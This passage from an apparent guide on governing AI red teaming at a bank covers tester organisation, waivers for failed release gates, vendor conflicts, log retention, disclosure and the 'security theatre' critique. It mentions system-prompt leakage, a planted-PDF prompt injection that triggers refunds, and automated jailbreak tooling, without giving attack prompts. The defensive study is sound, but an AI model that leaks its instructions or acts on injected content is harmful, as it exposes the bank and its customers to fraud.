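The bank also has to decide whether to put its testers in a central team, as Microsoft does. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. The team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and budget to fix them. A central team can recognise a fault it has already seen in another product, but it knows each product less well and can delay releases. If a bank had ten AI products and each needed 80 hours of red teaming a month, it would need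 five full-time testers.

Testers inside a product team can start earlier and know the software better, but they may share the developers' assumptions and answer to the manager who wants to launch. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI. One said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Another recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defenders should win. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

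The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, so an established bank may treat its testers better. But testers anywhere could feel pressure if their manager also owns the launch date. Outside testers avoid that pressure, but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that external teams often can't enforce a recommendation to block a release, while internal teams may never make one because of conflicting interests.

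A mixture would probably suit the bank best. Testers in the product team would run the quick tests on each change. A central team would keep the hidden attacks, lead the red teaming before releases and report to the risk manager. Outside testers would attack the assistant once a year and send their report to the risk manager and the product team.

The central team should also get involved before developers build anything. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it came just before release. By then, fixing a design flaw is expensive. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want testers to challenge a project from the start and ask, among other things, whether it needs AI at all. At the bank, somebody should have asked whether the assistant needed to issue refunds or only to prepare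 them for staff.

### Waiving a failed gate

Releasing a version that has failed a gate is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a new version of the assistant fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, but reveals its system prompt more often than the gate allows. Holding back the release would leave customers exposed to the flaw, which is the worse problem.

The bank allows a waiver only if it has a named approver, a compensating control and an expiry date. The approver must be accountable for the possible loss and can't belong to the team that wants the release. The compensating control has to reduce the same risk as the failed gate, and the testers have to check it before the release. An illustrative waiver might read:

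| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failed gate | System prompt leaked in 11 of 200 attempts; the limit is 7 |
| Reason for release | Fixes a flaw that attackers are using |
| Approver | Head of operational risk |
| Compensating control | Developers have removed the internal policy text from the prompt; the reply check blocks the rest |
| Evidence | 200 fresh attempts with the control on, 2 leaks |
| Expires | In 30 days |

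The pipeline should enforce the expiry date. If nobody has fixed the fault after 30 days, the assistant loses the affected feature or goes back to an earlier version, whichever the waiver specifies. A renewal needs a more senior approver, because otherwise a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

No waiver should cover a working attack that sends refunds to the wrong account, although the bank could release that version with the refund tool switched off. The risk manager should count the waivers for each gate. If versions fail a gate and receive waivers most months, the gate is either too strict or covers a risk the bank has decided to accept. Either way, the bank should change the gate openly.

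### Testing tools that belong to model makers

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, the company behind the testing tool of the same name. The bank might use promptfoo to compare an OpenAI model with its rivals, in which case OpenAI would own the tool used to evaluate its own model.

OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents, and continue developing the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they would maintain the open-source tools for use with any model and support a diverse range of providers. OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. That pledge may protect less than it seems to, because OWASP had already found a proprietary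 licence on the red-teaming part of the code.

OpenAI's purchase of promptfoo could improve the tool, because its developers gain money and access to OpenAI's research, but it also raises a concern about incentives. TinyFish, a newsletter, points out that promptfoo's default grader runs on GPT-5 and that OpenAI has announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform. TinyFish compares the situation to that of credit-rating agencies before 2008. Debt issuers paid for their own ratings, which became inflated without anyone having to act in bad faith.

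The bank can test for this kind of bias by having people label 200 transcripts from each candidate model and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. Suppose the grader catches 90% of successful attacks on rival models but only 75% on its own maker's model. If attacks succeed 8% of the time on every model, the measured rates would be 7.2% for the rivals and 6% for the maker's model, ignoring false alarms, and the bank might choose the wrong model. The bank should therefore replace the default grader with one from a company whose model is not in the comparison. It should also keep a working copy of the version it relies on.

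Security companies have been buying testing firms too. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced an agreement on 28 April 2025 to buy Protect AI, which made the prompt-injection classifier in several of the tests described earlier. It later confirmed that the purchase was complete. The combined business offers model scanning, red teaming and runtime protection, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*. Check Point gives similar reasons for buying Lakera, which sells guardrails and red teaming. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* puts the prices at $650 million for Protect AI and about $300 million for Lakera. It also lists several other deals, including Cato Networks' purchase of Aim Security, the company that found EchoLeak.

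Acquisitions continued in November 2026, when CrowdStrike said it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode to add monitoring and pre-deployment testing (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). These deals are still a small part of the security market. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, counts 13 deals involving AI companies among 426 security deals in 2025, up from eight the year before.

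A supplier that sells both guardrails and red teaming can quickly turn a red-teaming finding into a new guardrail rule, and the bank has only one contract to manage. But the supplier has a reason to test with attacks that its own guardrail already catches. The bank can buy both services from one supplier, as long as the attacks used to decide on a purchase or a release come from someone else.

### How long to keep customers' prompts

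The SOC wants to keep every conversation for years and the bank's privacy officer wants to delete them quickly, both with good reason. Majumdar and colleagues describe old logs as a continuing privacy risk and also as a useful record of how a system fails. At a million requests a day, a year of full text covers 365 million requests and 30 days covers 30 million, so a thief who copied the larger store would get about twelve times as much. But with 30-day retention, the bank would no longer have the text of the first conversations affected by a file that someone planted six weeks ago.

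The bank can decide how long to keep conversations by checking the age of the oldest one needed in each past investigation. Suppose 19 out of 20 investigations needed nothing more than 30 days old. The privacy officer, who owns this decision, could then set 30 days for ordinary conversations and a year for the roughly 970 sessions that the classifier flags each day. In the remaining case, investigators would have to work from the document IDs, scores and decisions, which the bank keeps for longer.

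Masking personal details before storage involves a similar trade-off. Deleting every email address also deletes the one an attacker wanted the data sent to. The software can instead replace each address with its own fixed code. Analysts can then find 40 conversations that mention the same unfamiliar address without seeing any customer's address, and a few authorised people can look up the original. The text still isn't anonymous, because customers often describe themselves in their own words.

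### Publishing what the red team found

Keeping the bank's findings secret may leave other organisations that use the same LLM exposed to the same attack, but publishing everything would let attackers copy the methods that worked. Testing tools can also help attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's PyRIT can jailbreak models automatically.

Disclosure of red-teaming results varies widely. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and found that only three had led to the publication of specific harmful examples, including one whose full set of 38,961 attacks was released. They recommend that reports at least name the significant risks that testers knowingly left out.

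Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, withheld their full collection of attacks from the public but offered it on request to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. They also argue that a red-teaming report should include the instructions given to testers or, if those are too dangerous to publish, describe their length, the harms they covered and whether they included examples.

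The bank's head of security could decide each case according to who has to fix the fault. If it lies in the bank's own refund rule, the bank fixes it and can then publish the general lesson. If it lies in the LLM, the bank reports it privately to the supplier and agrees on a date for telling others, perhaps 90 days later. Majumdar and colleagues want shared centres that pass such reports to everyone affected, using a standard form. They also recommend legal protection, known as safe harbour, for outside researchers who follow agreed rules in good faith.

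The advice to name untested areas needs some care, because publicly announcing that nobody has tested customer uploads would show attackers where to start. The bank can disclose the gaps to auditors and to business customers who have agreed to keep them confidential, then publish the full list once it has closed them.

### Spending on tests or on narrower permissions

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that an LLM given untrusted text can produce any output. If that is right, limiting the damage a tool can do may be more useful than another month of testing.

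Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an attack like the merchant's PDF, which could cost $300,000. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. The bank could spend $32,000 a year on an extra 320 hours of red teaming, which might halve the chance of an attack and save $30,000 a year. Or it could spend $10,000 once to build the daily cap of $3,000 in refunds per merchant, which would cut the expected loss to $600 a year. With the cap in place, the extra testing would save only about $300 a year against this attack.

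However, the cap has a running cost because staff have to approve honest refunds above it. If each approval costs $5, about 27 such refunds a day would be enough to make the cap not worthwhile in its first year. The product team can check old refund records to see how many refunds a day would have needed approval.

Testing is still necessary for harms that limiting permissions can't prevent, such as dangerous advice, and for checking that the cap works. In practice, the problem is often that a security team has a budget for testers but can't order changes to the product, so it keeps buying tests. The risk manager should hold one budget for testing and product changes, and compare the two for each attack.

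### Is red teaming security theatre?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues criticised AI red teaming as security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They studied six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Public information often did not show whether anyone had dealt with the problems properly.

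Their conclusion was narrower than the word "theatre" suggests. They objected to treating red teaming as an answer to every risk, but accepted that it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss, and that companies might do useful work in private. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) builds on this criticism and treats red teaming partly as a public gesture that companies use to show they are already acting on people's concerns.

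An engineer at an e-commerce business told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety. The engineer said that being the safest would make the product worse for customers, and that regulators would probably go after the least compliant company. Other testers they interviewed mainly checked whether a chatbot would repeat words from an official list of banned terms.

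The 2026 study of instructions adds experimental evidence that an exercise can give misleading reassurance even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For each version, the same attacking model wrote 100 attacks against each of five target models, 22,500 in all.

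Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). On GLM-5.2, a well-protected model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when aimed at physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when the instructions named a specific harm. A company could therefore halve its reported attack success rate by rewriting a page of instructions, without changing the model or meaning to mislead anyone.

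The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the others, because they rest on five sets of instructions that also differed in other ways. A single LLM judged all the attacks, though the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the work with a frontier model, first as attacker and then as target. For the bank, the lesson is to treat the instructions as part of the coverage statement and to run important tests with several wordings. The researchers also point out that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

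Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing partly in reply to the sceptics, see red teaming as a way to find faults that product teams then fix, over repeated rounds, until an attack costs more than it is worth. They don't claim that it can prove a system safe. In one case, an outdated component in a video-processing application could have let an attacker reach internal systems, and the developers updated and isolated the component. This is a convincing example of useful work, but it comes from Microsoft's account of its own team, and a few case studies can't show what share of all findings led to a fix.

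Another reply, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), accepts much of the criticism and proposes that third parties run large public testing exercises, although it notes that few people have tried this. Outsiders would be freer to report bad news, but they would still depend on the developer to act on it.

Recent results leave little doubt that testers find real weaknesses. Participants in a challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and every model failed at some point, according to VentureBeat. The security firm CyberCX found at least one severe problem in half of its AI penetration tests in 2025, compared with 26% of its web application tests, according to Shadow AI Watch. CyberCX sells these tests, and its customers may have sent it their riskiest AI systems.

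But finding many faults doesn't answer the charge of theatre, which is mainly about what happens to the faults afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming performative if nobody tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes. The bank can measure this directly. Suppose the red team reports 40 faults in a year. Developers fix 34, which then pass a retest, the risk manager waives four, two are overdue, and the findings delay two releases. That record would clearly show that the work had changed something, whereas the same 40 faults in next year's report would show that it hadn't.

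Before each exercise starts, the risk manager can also ask which result would stop or change the release. If none would, the bank should spend the money on narrower permissions instead.
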